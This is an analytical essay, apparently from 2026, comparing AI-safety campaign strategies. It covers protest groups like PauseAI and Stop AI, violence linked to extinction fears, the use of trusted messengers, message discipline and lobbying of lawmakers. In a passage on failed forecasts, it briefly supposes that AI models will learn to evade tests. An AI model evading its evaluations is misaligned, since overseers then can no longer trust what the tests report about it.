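Weiss-Blatt thinks warnings of imminent extinction can lead to violence even when nobody has called for it, because almost any sacrifice looks small beside extinction, and a young, anxious person looking for a purpose may act on this reasoning. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but "is raising the stakes about doom". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, likewise blamed the firebombing on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

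What the two men wrote and said provides some evidence for this. Moreno-Gama's document was partly about extinction, and a blog in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kirchner said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of people he loved. Fear of extinction therefore probably influenced whom they were angry with. It is harder to say whether either man would otherwise have stayed peaceful. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as the defence maintains, he might have fixed on some other fear had there been no warnings about AI.

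Researchers could test the claim by following people who hear many of these warnings and similar people who hear few, then comparing how many threats each group makes. But violence is so rare that the study would probably miss a real effect. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, which would be about 45 million Americans. If this belief gave each of them an extra one-in-20-million chance per year of attacking someone, there would be about two more attacks a year, a serious problem that no survey could detect. The order of events within a single case may be more informative. Prosecutors could look at whether Moreno-Gama became interested in violence before or after he started reading about AI.

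Violence over AI also occurs without any sign of extinction fears. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's house and left a note that read "no data centers", according to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026). A campaign that spoke only about present-day harms would face a similar accusation after an attack like this. Another difficulty with Lehane's version of the argument is that Altman, OpenAI's own chief executive, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" while asking people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

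PauseAI replies that frightened people will look for something to do, and that an organised group gives them peaceful options. It argues that if such groups didn't exist, isolated and desperate people would be left "without anyone urging restraint". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same point to Goldman. This reply combines two claims, that activism gives people an outlet and that fellow members notice when someone becomes dangerous.

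Kirchner's case counts against the first claim and supports the second. He had plenty of outlets for his activism, since he helped found a group, blocked doors and went to court, but he still grew frustrated at how slowly things were moving. His colleagues noticed, cut him off from the money and warned the police and the AI companies. City Journal, which has little sympathy for the movement, gave Stop AI credit for raising the alarm. Moreno-Gama had peaceful options too, but he never went beyond the chat server, so nobody in either group knew him well enough to see a change. A public forum attracts frightened people but gives them little of the close contact with other members that is supposed to restrain them.

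Evidence for PauseAI's position would have to come from comparing cities where it has active branches with similar cities where it doesn't. The study could count threats against AI companies, which the companies presumably record. Threats are much more common than attacks, so a difference would be easier to detect. But branches would tend to open where more people were already worried, so the study would have to compare how the number of threats changed after a branch opened.

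Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, distinguishes people who want to destroy technology by force from people who want to regulate or pause it. The distinction is between aims, and someone could still move from one group to the other, as Kirchner may have done. Lubrano also argues that ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment and, at the margins, extreme behaviour. In this account, the English textile workers known as Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them. If Lubrano is right, threats should rise when governments reject petitions or bills and fall when governments act on them. Researchers could test this by comparing the dates of threats with the dates of government decisions.

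Weiss-Blatt and PauseAI could both be right. If a campaign doubled the number of people who fear extinction and its branches halved the chance that each of them became violent, the expected number of attacks would stay the same. By the same reasoning, a campaign that spread alarm much faster than it built branches would increase the expected number of attacks. This is a concern for PauseAI UK, whose new sign-ups in September 2026 far outnumbered the volunteers it could rely on.

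### Should experts keep away from activists?

Some people who work on AI policy want to avoid any association with activism, even when it is peaceful and lawful. Anton Leicht's argument against building a popular movement is the best-known version of this view. An official who meets a safety researcher relies on the researcher for technical advice without a political motive. If the official's colleagues associate the subject with protesters who chain doors, the meeting becomes harder to justify, and the official may call an economist instead. Younger researchers may avoid the field because of the same association. Activists may damage a reputation that experts they have never met spent years building.

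Activists answer that staying away from protests gives the experts little protection. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, super PACs backed by the AI industry call the AI safety community in general "doomers", including people who have never protested. Merve Hickok, head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, says that policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or push back against. Hickok blames the funding for both camps, which would have polarised the subject even without protests.

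Activists also say that protest helps the experts. Politicians sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue is so important. Some people close to power already worry about AI but fear looking odd if they admit it. Each news story about a march makes the subject a little more ordinary, which makes it less risky for them to speak up.

The evidence so far is fairly favorable to the activists. In December 2025, weeks after the lockdown at OpenAI, MPs held the debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed. Two months later, PauseAI held its conference inside the European Parliament. Stop AI wasn't involved in either event. Leicht worries that people won't distinguish between the groups, but these politicians evidently did. Officials who were put off are harder to count, because quietly declining a meeting leaves no record.

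The attack on Altman's home could have been a better test of Leicht's view. Elmore was travelling to Washington that week to prepare a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. If many offices had cancelled, that would have been strong evidence for the view, but nobody appears to have published a count of cancellations. Researchers could also send congressional staff the same briefing on AI risk, tell a randomly chosen half that the author works with a protest group, and compare how useful the two halves find it.

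Experts may be right to keep their distance from protest groups even if the average harm to their reputations is small. A researcher who advises a government hostile to protesters has more to lose than one who writes for the public. Publicly disagreeing with a particular tactic, which helped moderate groups in the Austrian experiment, is different from refusing all contact with people who hold lawful marches.

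### Rich donors and friendly companies

Trusted messengers rarely block doors, but their ties to AI companies and donors can hurt their reputations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer there was "a real risk" of people in AI safety being "too cozy with AI companies". He feared that this made them reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. A scientist with former students at Anthropic and a research grant from a technology donor can be sincere, but an audience that learns of these ties may wonder what they have left out.

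Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, have been the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and both invested early in Anthropic. The industry's super PACs therefore say that the "doomers" want regulation because it would favour Anthropic over its rivals. Whether this accusation makes sense depends on what the messenger is asking for. Costly testing rules might help a company that already does a lot of testing, but a treaty that halted all frontier development would stop Anthropic too, so an investor who wanted to profit from Anthropic would be foolish to fund a campaign for one.

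David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has gone further and blamed consumers' negative feelings about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Many of the organisations do share the same few wealthy funders, but that is a weak explanation of public opinion. Most of the donors' money went on influencing insiders, which the public hardly noticed, and the money can't easily explain why a truck driver in Minnesota worries about self-driving trucks. Sacks has also launched an AI super PAC, so his side has wealthy backers too.

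The charge of depending on wealthy backers is easier to make against some campaigners than others. Stop AI had no such backers and once crudely told a critic on social media that it was poor. PauseAI is small, but it takes money from the Future of Life Institute. Messengers are the most exposed because their value depends on seeming independent. The risk is greatest for paid creators and mild for an unpaid pastor who uses a campaign's sermon notes.

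### When the forecast fails

IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that Nate Soares has stopped paying into his retirement account because he believes that advanced AI could cause human extinction within a decade. The decision is good evidence that he means what he says, but journalists could use it to question his credibility if the extinction he fears has not happened by 2036.

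A forecaster who gives disaster a low probability should lose little credibility if it doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the forecaster is right and that the true risk is almost zero. The forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, and ten years pass safely. A safe decade had a 90% chance if the forecaster was right and was practically certain otherwise, so the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall only from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. If the forecaster had said 90%, it should fall to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

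Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk was "above 10%", but it spread alongside news of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and the headline of IBTimes UK's *100 Million Views* (2026) called it a warning "That AI Could Kill Humanity". Many readers will remember that somebody at Anthropic said everyone might die by about 2036. If they are alive in 2037, some will consider the warning a false alarm, even though Hubinger thought survival was possible and perhaps likely.

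Unlike most forecasters, someone who predicts human extinction can't gain credit for being right, because nobody would be left to give it. The forecast can only damage their reputation or leave it unchanged. Messengers can reduce this risk by also predicting smaller events that people would live to see, such as the next kind of test that AI models will learn to evade. Someone who got several of these right would have a record to point to if the predicted extinction date passed.

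Stop AI's original website warned of runaway self-improvement and doom from any model trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. The group later dropped the prediction, and by late 2025, according to Techdirt, dozens of models had used more than 10^25, a hundred times as much. Hardly anyone noticed the failed forecast, because Stop AI had little reputation to lose. Geoffrey Hinton had far more to lose when he said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists, and critics still bring up the remark, but Hinton remains the scientist AI campaigns cite most. There seems to be no recorded case of a messenger losing an audience over a failed forecast about AI risk, perhaps because most of the deadlines are still years away.

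A pastor would probably suffer more from a wrong prediction than Hinton did. Scientists publicly revise their estimates as part of their work, and Hinton could point to everything he had got right. A pastor who repeats a scientist's date can't revise it without asking the scientist, and has no other predictions to point to. The pastor also needs the congregation's trust for other work, such as comforting the dying and settling family quarrels. A member who followed Soares's example, stopped saving and ended up poor in old age would find little comfort in an explanation about probabilities.

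If a pastor loses credibility by repeating a dated prediction that fails, the campaign might hardly be affected, since it can recruit another pastor. It therefore has less reason than the pastor to protect the pastor's reputation. Campaigners could reduce the risk by giving clergy material without dates. A pastor can truthfully say that some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone, and that will still have been true if nothing happens.

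### Which risks matter most?

The table compares the main risks. The ratings are rough judgements, and only the first rests on any count of incidents.

| Risk | Strategy | Likelihood | Severity | Can campaigners undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone loosely tied to a group threatens or attacks people | Protest | High | Small so far, very large if someone dies | Not after a death |
| Officials and experts avoid the subject | Protest | Moderate | Moderate | Slowly |
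| Audiences see messengers as tools of donors or AI companies | Messengers | High among opponents, moderate elsewhere | Moderate | Mostly, through disclosure and new funders |
| A dated forecast fails | Messengers | High if the date passes safely | Small for a campaign, large for a pastor | Partly |

Two incidents became national news in the year or so to December 2026. If such incidents kept happening independently at a rate of two a year, the chance of at least one more within a year would be about 86%. At half that rate, it would be 63%. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the movement is growing, so the true chance could be higher.

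The incidents have done less visible damage than campaigners feared. In the Pew and AP-NORC polls, about the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in late September, five months after the firebombing, as in February. Warnings from company insiders in September may have hidden a fall in that share, and both polls asked about AI rather than the protest groups. But a large backlash against the cause would probably have shown up in them. Nobody was hurt in either attack on OpenAI's people or property, and the public would surely have reacted differently if an engineer had been murdered.

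Elmore expects the groups' reputations to recover as people learn more about AI and find it harder "to paint [all of us] with one brush". That is plausible after a threat or a burnt gate, but people would bring up a killing in debates about a pause for years, and lawful groups would have to answer for it.

The two strategies also differ in how much campaigners can do in advance to prevent reputational damage. Anyone can join a public chat server, and PauseAI can't know what a stranger who posts every three weeks is planning. It could hold newcomers' first conversations in person or by phone, which would bring in fewer people but give members a better chance of noticing trouble. The messengers' donors have an easier job because they could publish a full list of the people they fund at any time.

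## How does each strategy keep to its message?

Campaigners can't control what strangers do in their name, and can only partly control what their own supporters say. Message discipline means keeping everyone who speaks for a campaign to the same claims and demand. Without it, a group risks mission drift, in which other aims gradually replace the original one as the group grows or takes on allies. PauseAI tries to prevent drift with written rules. Campaigners who rely on trusted messengers can't impose such rules, since audiences believe these messengers partly because they speak their own minds.

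### One demand

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that politicians notice a movement when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, and da Rui and Fournes base PauseAI's approach on this. A politician who receives a thousand letters asking for a treaty can see that a thousand voters want the same thing. If the letters asked for ten different things, the politician could grant the easiest one and ignore the others.

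A single demand may also make a group harder to take over. Some critics fear that AI companies would steer a large, vague movement towards rules that protect their own position. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator they say the railways captured. Fournes replies that a movement with a precise demand is much harder to capture, because members can see when somebody offers them something else. PauseAI UK sees its name as a safeguard, because the group can't quietly drop a demand that the name contains.

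A precise demand also attracts some people. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes joining a march in San Francisco that July from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. The marchers wanted the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan was impressed that the companies could conceivably meet this demand, and would have stayed away from a march about "AI BAD".

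By November, however, Stop the AI Race was calling for a treaty between the United States and China against superintelligence. Someone who supported a conditional promise by companies may not support such a treaty. The group had a good reason to change its demand, since the two presidents were about to meet, but a group that keeps adapting its demand to events will find it harder to become known for a single demand.

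PauseAI has consistently demanded a pause but has given different conditions for ending it. In its charter, PauseAI (2026) wants the pause to last until binding international safety standards are in place. In its campaign about jobs, it wants the pause to last until developers can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. Governments could conceivably agree on standards within a few years, whereas PauseAI thinks researchers very likely won't learn how to make advanced AI safe within the next decade. The two pauses could therefore differ in length by many years, which would matter a great deal to anyone negotiating a treaty, though few people at a march would notice.

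### The rules and their limits

The charter, adopted in March 2026, grants national chapters "significant local autonomy" but commits them to a common mission, values and message. Each chapter adopts a small set of founding documents, which it may add to but not contradict. PauseAI's *Core Positions* lists ten claims that every spokesperson should be able to explain, including that AI progress is unlikely to stall without regulation and that building superintelligence before solving the problem of control could threaten civilisation.

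The eighth position limits what chapters can say about present-day harms. PauseAI accepts that disinformation, bias and job losses are real, but considers it "a fundamental error" to address only these. PauseAI France can therefore campaign for translators who are losing work, but it can't tell journalists that talk of extinction is a distraction. The call for a pause is in the charter, not in any of the ten positions. The last position is that citizens and governments should make an informed decision about AI, which sounds rather like Pull the Plug's demand for citizens' assemblies.

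The main penalty for a chapter that breaks these rules is losing the PauseAI name, because chapters use the brand under a licence that the global organisation can revoke. The global organisation also plans to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, though it hadn't finished taking them over by June 2026. Da Rui and Fournes therefore call drift "reversible by design".

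That is probably true of a new chapter with a few volunteers. But PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, and has launched ten local groups since December 2025. If it lost the licence, it could carry on under another name and keep most of its members. The licence also can't help if the global leadership drifts from the message. In that case the board, which includes PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, would have to notice and act.

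PauseAI controls contact with journalists more directly. Local groups pass requests from regional media to their national chapter, and important or national requests go to the global communications director. In Germany, one named lobbyist also handles contact with policymakers. Referring media requests in this way keeps inexperienced volunteers from improvising on national television, but it takes time, and a journalist with an afternoon deadline may call another group.

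PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, which every member signs, is one of the group's founding documents, but it protects the group's reputation, while the others protect its message. It tells members to "critique ideas, not people" and bans threats, harassment and ridicule, with penalties from an informal reminder to a permanent ban. A member could talk only about data centres for an entire meeting without breaking it. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, which also protects the group's reputation, adds a pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression.

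Many members may not share the group's main concern. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's essay, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. This is one volunteer's impression of one national group, but it is plausible because extinction ranks low when pollsters ask people about their worries. The Australian chapter accepts these members but tries to keep its core message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When somebody raises data centres, its volunteers try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

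About 200 people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI. If the Australian estimate held everywhere, around 100 of them would be mainly worried about something other than extinction. PauseAI also grows by having organisers train new organisers, so its focus on extinction could weaken with each generation. If each generation passed on that focus to 90% of the people it trained, only 59% of the fifth generation would have it. Central training material limits the loss because new organisers learn from it as well as from whoever recruited them.

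Experienced people can catch problems that no document covers. At a meeting of national chapters, someone proposed guidelines for ethical investment that accounted for catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative who had worked on climate warned that companies could set up a sham version to look responsible, as some had done with environmental labels. PauseAI's messaging rules wouldn't have stopped the proposal, since it was entirely about catastrophic risk.

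### Two groups with one name

The rules also apply only inside the federation. PauseAI US is legally separate, and in 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of the group in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The two groups want much the same treaty, but they disagreed over Holly Elmore's public criticism of individuals, including people who work at AI companies or cooperate with them. "We do not attack their character," PauseAI wrote, and it linked this rule to its commitment to nonviolence.

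Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, has defended Elmore's approach. He argues that people who join AI companies mostly hear praise for it online, so it is valuable for someone to tell them that the work is morally wrong. Several readers of PauseAI's announcement also objected to treating criticism of character as close to violence, since a movement that wants companies to keep their promises has to discuss whether the people making them are honest.

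One reader suggested that organisations stick to observations, such as that a company weakened a safety promise, and leave judgements about character to individuals. This seems sensible, because PauseAI can check whether a company changed its policy but can't speak for thousands of supporters on whether the company's chief executive is a bad person. Elmore could still have said most of the same things, but not on behalf of PauseAI US.

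PauseAI had no licence to revoke in this case. Another reader proposed that a funder persuade Elmore to hand over the PauseAI US name and start a group with a more combative name. Until something like that happens, many people will keep crediting or blaming each group for what the other does.

### Allies with other grievances

PauseAI US has long welcomed anyone who wants a pause, whatever the reason, including artists, actors and climate activists. This works as long as a pause would help with all their grievances. The table gives a rough judgement of how much it would help.

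| Grievance | What a pause in frontier AI would do about it |
|---|---|
| Losing control of superintelligence | Postpone the danger for as long as the pause held |
| Job losses | Prevent some future losses, but employers could keep adopting existing AI |
| Water use by data centres | Perhaps slow new construction, but leave existing centres running |
| AI companies copying artists' work | Nothing about models they have already trained |
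| Military AI | Nothing about systems that armies already have |
| The power of technology companies | Perhaps protect today's leaders from new rivals |

A pause addresses the campaigners' concern much better than most of their allies' concerns. Sloan supports a pause but expects businesses to take decades to absorb the AI they already have. An illustrator who has lost commissions to existing image generators could therefore help win a pause and be no better off.

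The London march in February 2026 brought many of these grievances together. According to Transformer, marchers often mentioned data centres and water, and a group of picture-book authors and illustrators carried a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store, hardly mentioned AI.

Accounts differ on how much PauseAI talked about extinction when it marched alongside these groups. Transformer reports that PauseAI's leaders spoke of existential risk. But a marcher who commented on da Rui and Fournes's essay recalled a PauseAI speech that didn't mention it, and had noticed the same omission in the group's British campaigns to contact MPs. Both accounts of the march could be accurate, because several people from PauseAI spoke. Irina Tavera, its organising director, warned about autonomous weapons in one speech.

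The same marcher disputed Da Rui and Fournes's account of the assembly afterwards. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The marcher remembered people sharing their worries at tables of about eight, and then someone from each table reading out a list. According to the marcher, extinction was on several lists because people who already believed in the risk had brought it up, and the organisers had chosen the demand for a pause before the march began. The marcher's account is more detailed, though one person can't know what everyone at the other tables concluded. PauseAI could have largely settled the question by asking people about a pause when they arrived and again when they left.

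Some marchers adopted PauseAI's word, "pause", for what they wanted. The volunteer who wrote about the march for Extinction Rebellion UK, and who came as a mother and a creative worker, described the crowd as asking for a pause. She also compared the mood to "a collective intake of breath", which is quite different from an enforceable ban on training larger models.

In October, groups worried about superintelligence joined an American walkout organised by Irreplaceable, which says it wants to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI", according to KQED. By contrast, PauseAI's plan for avoiding the Luddite label calls for keeping apart from general anti-AI feeling. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke outside OpenAI's office, in front of signs about water, data centres and unelected technology companies. All of the protesters could support a freeze, but a passer-by who read the signs would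 have had no reason to connect it with extinction.

The partners also associated the walkout with the political left. Irreplaceable lists the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, which is named after the American immigration enforcement agency. A conservative who wanted AI slowed down might well have stayed away. PauseAI tries to choose allies and language that appeal across the political mainstream, and a coalition like this one makes that harder even when its demand is nearly identical to PauseAI's.

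Stop AI moved furthest from a single concern. It began by demanding a permanent ban on superintelligence, but its November list of objections ranged from AI research to schools and the military. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't remove chatbots from classrooms or targeting programs from armies. One long list doesn't prove that the group has drifted, because it can add objections without giving up its first demand. But a politician can respond only to the item about schools and claim to have listened.

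The main danger of a broad coalition is that a government can satisfy some of its members without meeting its central demand. Suppose that 1,000 people march for a pause, 500 mainly because of extinction and 125 each because of jobs, water, children's safety and art. A government that restricted children's use of chatbots and data centres' use of water might satisfy 250 of them without slowing frontier AI. The other 750 would still want more, but the coalition would have shrunk by a quarter and the government could point to its new laws.

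Without allies, though, there might have been only 500 marchers. *You should come to the AI protest*, an invitation to one march, told readers to expect people who cared about water or child safety, or who refused to use AI at all. It described coalitions as necessary but said explicitly that the protest was for a conditional pause, for reasons ranging from extinction to human labour losing its value. The organisers accepted mixed motives in the crowd but kept the invitation to a single demand, and an open march probably doesn't allow much more discipline than that.

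### Jobs first, extinction later

PauseAI itself has also started campaigning on another grievance. For part of 2026, its chapters ran a campaign about work, which da Rui and Fournes describe as an "accessible entry point" to a deeper conversation about catastrophic risk. In France, the newspaper Le Monde reported on the campaign's survey, supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, and there were demonstrations in three cities.

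PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job* starts with lawyers, teachers, drivers and other workers whom AI companies hope to replace. It then discusses automated decisions about loans, bail and medical diagnoses. After about 370 words, it reports that leading scientists have warned of human extinction. Later, PauseAI writes that this is "not a campaign to save any one job" and asks for a pause.

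The case for this approach is that the campaigners believe every part of it. Companies are trying to build AI that can do most human work, and PauseAI thinks the same race could end in people losing control. People explaining a danger normally start with what the listener already knows. PauseAI's *Core Messaging and Talking Points* tells spokespeople to begin with examples such as AI replacing customer service workers, and then explain that far more powerful systems are coming. Messages about jobs also did best in Seismic's test, so a campaign that opened with extinction might lose people before they heard the argument.

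The case against leaving extinction until last is that a campaign shows its priorities by what it puts first. Many visitors will read the headline, send an email and never read about extinction. Some people in AI safety argue that anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone should say so plainly, because politicians can't respond sensibly to a danger if the people who believe in it keep mentioning it last. Workers who join to defend their jobs may also feel used if they later find that the organisers mainly want to talk about superintelligence.

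Whether this is concealment depends on what people can reasonably learn before they act. The jobs page is not concealment, since it openly mentions extinction and even disclaims the goal a worried employee might expect. A speech or a letter to an MP that never mentions extinction would be concealment if fear of extinction was the reason for it. The London marcher's complaint about PauseAI UK is therefore more serious than any complaint about the jobs page.

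The campaign could still mislead people in smaller ways. PauseAI tells readers that the companies are racing to automate "every job on the planet", but the OpenAI mission statement it quotes refers to "most economically valuable work". PauseAI France collected more than 70 testimonies and reused them as campaign material. Somebody who described losing work as a translator should know whether their story will appear in an argument about extinction. And if PauseAI showed politicians the French emails as proof that voters fear extinction, it would be claiming more than the senders said.

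It is also unclear whether people who join because of jobs will come to care about extinction. PauseAI has tried something similar, when an organiser persuaded a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art to share its material. Nobody joined through the group, and campaigns about copyright got little attention. The organiser had expected concern about copyright to lead to concern about extinction, much as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. He or she concluded instead that the group should put extinction first in everything it did. One Facebook group is weak evidence, and jobs affect far more people than copyright does. PauseAI could find out by asking new members what worries them most, then asking again a year later. If those who joined because of jobs still rank extinction last, the campaign is recruiting people whose goals differ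 from PauseAI's.

### People who speak for themselves

A campaign has no formal power to stop a trusted messenger from going off message. It can brief a pastor or a scientist, correct their mistakes and stop inviting them, but writing their words for them risks the independence that makes them useful. For example, the evangelical leaders who wrote to President Trump supported limits on AI but also told him that America must win the AI race. A campaigner for a pause would not have included the claim about the race, but without it the letter might have sounded less like the work of Trump's allies.

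PauseAI also relies on this independence. Its *Communication Strategy* tells speakers to defer to experts, because listeners might dismiss a warning this extreme as crazy if it came only from activists. The advice works only if the experts aren't activists themselves. According to Fournes, Yoshua Bengio keeps some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a position in the middle ground. This deprives the group of a famous supporter, but it lets volunteers cite him as an outsider.

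Talking points that keep a spokesperson consistent on television could make a volunteer less convincing in conversation with a neighbour. Da Rui and Fournes want volunteers to take the message about catastrophic risk and a pause to people who trust them, using "shared language". But if three members of a choir repeat the same sentence about systems far more powerful than the ones on your phone, a fourth may conclude that they attended the same training session, whereas three people explaining their worries in their own words would come across as three separate opinions.

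Campaigners who can't script their messengers can still choose them. In *FLI Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, the Future of Life Institute promises to publicise the stories of everyday Americans before the 2026 elections. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's leader, introduced the campaign by citing job losses, AI's intrusion into "our most intimate spaces" and its influence on young people. Each person who tells a story may be completely sincere, but the institute decides which stories to publicise and could leave out extinction without asking anyone to say something untrue. Selecting speakers raises the same question of honesty as the jobs campaign, and outsiders find it harder to check because they never see the stories the institute rejected.

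Joint declarations avoid scripting their signers by requiring very little agreement. An actors' union, a group of Christian leaders and PauseAI all signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but for different reasons. If researchers learned how to keep superintelligence under control, PauseAI would lose its main reason for a halt. Actors would still face machines, perhaps more of them, that could do their jobs, and some pastors would still object to making such a being, however obedient it was.

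The signatories don't have to agree on terms now, because nobody knows how to control superintelligence. They would have to agree if a government offered to negotiate, since one signatory might accept safety tests while another wanted protection for workers. The October 2025 statement postponed this problem by requiring both scientific agreement on safety and public support. A signatory who distrusted the scientists could still object that public support was lacking.

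### Consistency, honesty and breadth

PauseAI's rules make it more consistent than any collection of messengers, at least on its main demand. But its descriptions of when a pause should end vary, as do its speakers' references to extinction. Messengers are consistent only about the exact text they have signed. Team Human's creators gave reasons for supporting a slowdown that ranged from runaway AI to misinformation, and the campaign had no rule against giving different reasons.

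Messengers probably have the advantage in honesty, because they can leave out anything they don't believe. Honesty is harder for a volunteer who joined PauseAI over stolen artwork but keeps steering conversations back to extinction because the chapter wants that. The chapter could let such volunteers say that the group's main concern is extinction and their own is art, which would give officials an accurate account of both. PauseAI's advantage is that outsiders can hold it to its published positions, whereas nobody can look up what a funder told a YouTube creator.

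The two strategies achieve different kinds of breadth. Protest coalitions like Irreplaceable's have brought in many causes, mostly from one side of politics, while both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the superintelligence statement. Getting two opponents to sign one statement is much easier than getting their followers to march together. Marching takes more commitment than signing, so organisers of a march learn which allies will turn up. A declaration can keep its signatories for years without anyone learning whether they would do more than sign.

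## What makes lawmakers act on AI risk?

Marches and declarations can slow AI development only if governments respond to them. PauseAI thinks governments won't respond until politicians can see that enough voters care. ControlAI has won over many British politicians by meeting them and explaining the danger. Both groups want binding limits on frontier AI, so comparing their results is a rough test of whether lawmakers mainly need pressure or information.

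### PauseAI's argument

Da Rui and Fournes argue for organising the public in four steps.

1. Campaigners can convince many politicians in private that frontier AI is dangerous.
2. Acting on that conviction is costly for a politician whose voters haven't asked for it.
3. A constituency lowers the cost. The word here means voters who care about an issue, are organised, and form a group that politicians can see and count.
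4. Somebody therefore has to organise voters as well as brief politicians.

The claim about political risk matters most. A member of the European Parliament who proposed a halt would be opposing an industry her own government wants to attract, before her colleagues had taken a side. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares such a politician to a fund manager, whose clients forgive losses when the whole market falls but leave if only that manager loses money. A politician who speaks up early and turns out to be wrong likewise takes the blame alone, so ignoring AI along with everyone else is safer.

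At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member, told Da Rui and Fournes that she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act. Her answer fits the argument that lawmakers need public support, though asking for it is also a polite way of saying no. At the same conference, Brando Benifei suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to restrict development above certain levels of capability. Benifei had helped write the AI Act, so he probably risked less by taking this position. The political risk of acting seems to vary a lot between politicians, and campaigners can start with those for whom it is low.

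The argument also assumes that nothing short of a movement would make it easy enough for lawmakers to act. Opinion polls, famous signatories or a frightening accident might be enough. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much stronger reasons to keep developing it.

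Another objection is that PauseAI is organising in the wrong countries. A treaty would need the United States and China, and PauseAI has no chapter in either, since PauseAI US is a separate group. One reader who likes PauseAI's strategy guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it started with American politicians instead of Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. PauseAI's Australian volunteers replied that a smaller country can propose a treaty without seeming to give in to a rival. The French chapter seems to accept that the two big powers will decide the matter, since it called a march for 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*).

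### What politicians can see

Voters can't lower the cost of acting unless politicians notice them. Tilly's four signals describe what politicians look for.

| Signal | What it tells a politician | How PauseAI tries to show it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | These are sensible people | Experienced volunteers go to the meetings | Another group's arrests can spoil the impression |
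| Unity | They all want the same thing | A single demand | Many supporters joined for other reasons |
| Numbers | There are enough of them to matter | Emails, petitions and marches | Very few people in any one constituency |
| Commitment | They will still care on polling day | Volunteers who keep in touch for months | An email that takes a minute shows little |

Tilly suggested judging a movement's strength by multiplying its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A group that scores close to zero on one of these gets little benefit from the others, and a coalition that doubles its numbers but halves its unity is no stronger than before.

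The biggest weakness of AI campaigns is how few people take part. A few people may still be enough to get a meeting with a politician, though changing a politician's vote is much harder. When a co-founder of PauseAI Australia first met a politician's staff, the staff said no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The co-founder found this hard to believe, because polls showed that about four-fifths of people were worried, but later concluded that worried people mostly don't get in touch. In Tasmania, a single letter from a volunteer led an MP to offer a meeting. A tenth letter would presumably have made less difference than the first.

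Bill Moyer described four roles for campaigners to divide among themselves, and thought movements stall when one role is missing or crowds out the rest. Da Rui and Fournes count scientists like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the citizens, who make concern respectable, and ControlAI among the reformers, who brief officials. They think the movement's biggest shortage is of change agents, who organise ordinary people. But they call Moyer's scheme a rule of thumb, and PauseAI's volunteers don't stick to one role. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, thinks volunteers' quiet lobbying has achieved more than the protests. If he is right, part of PauseAI's record supports briefing politicians as a tactic.

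### Seventy briefings

The best evidence for briefing lawmakers comes from ControlAI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) describes its meetings with more than 70 British politicians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third were MPs, about a third sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three agreed to back ControlAI's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had warned ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

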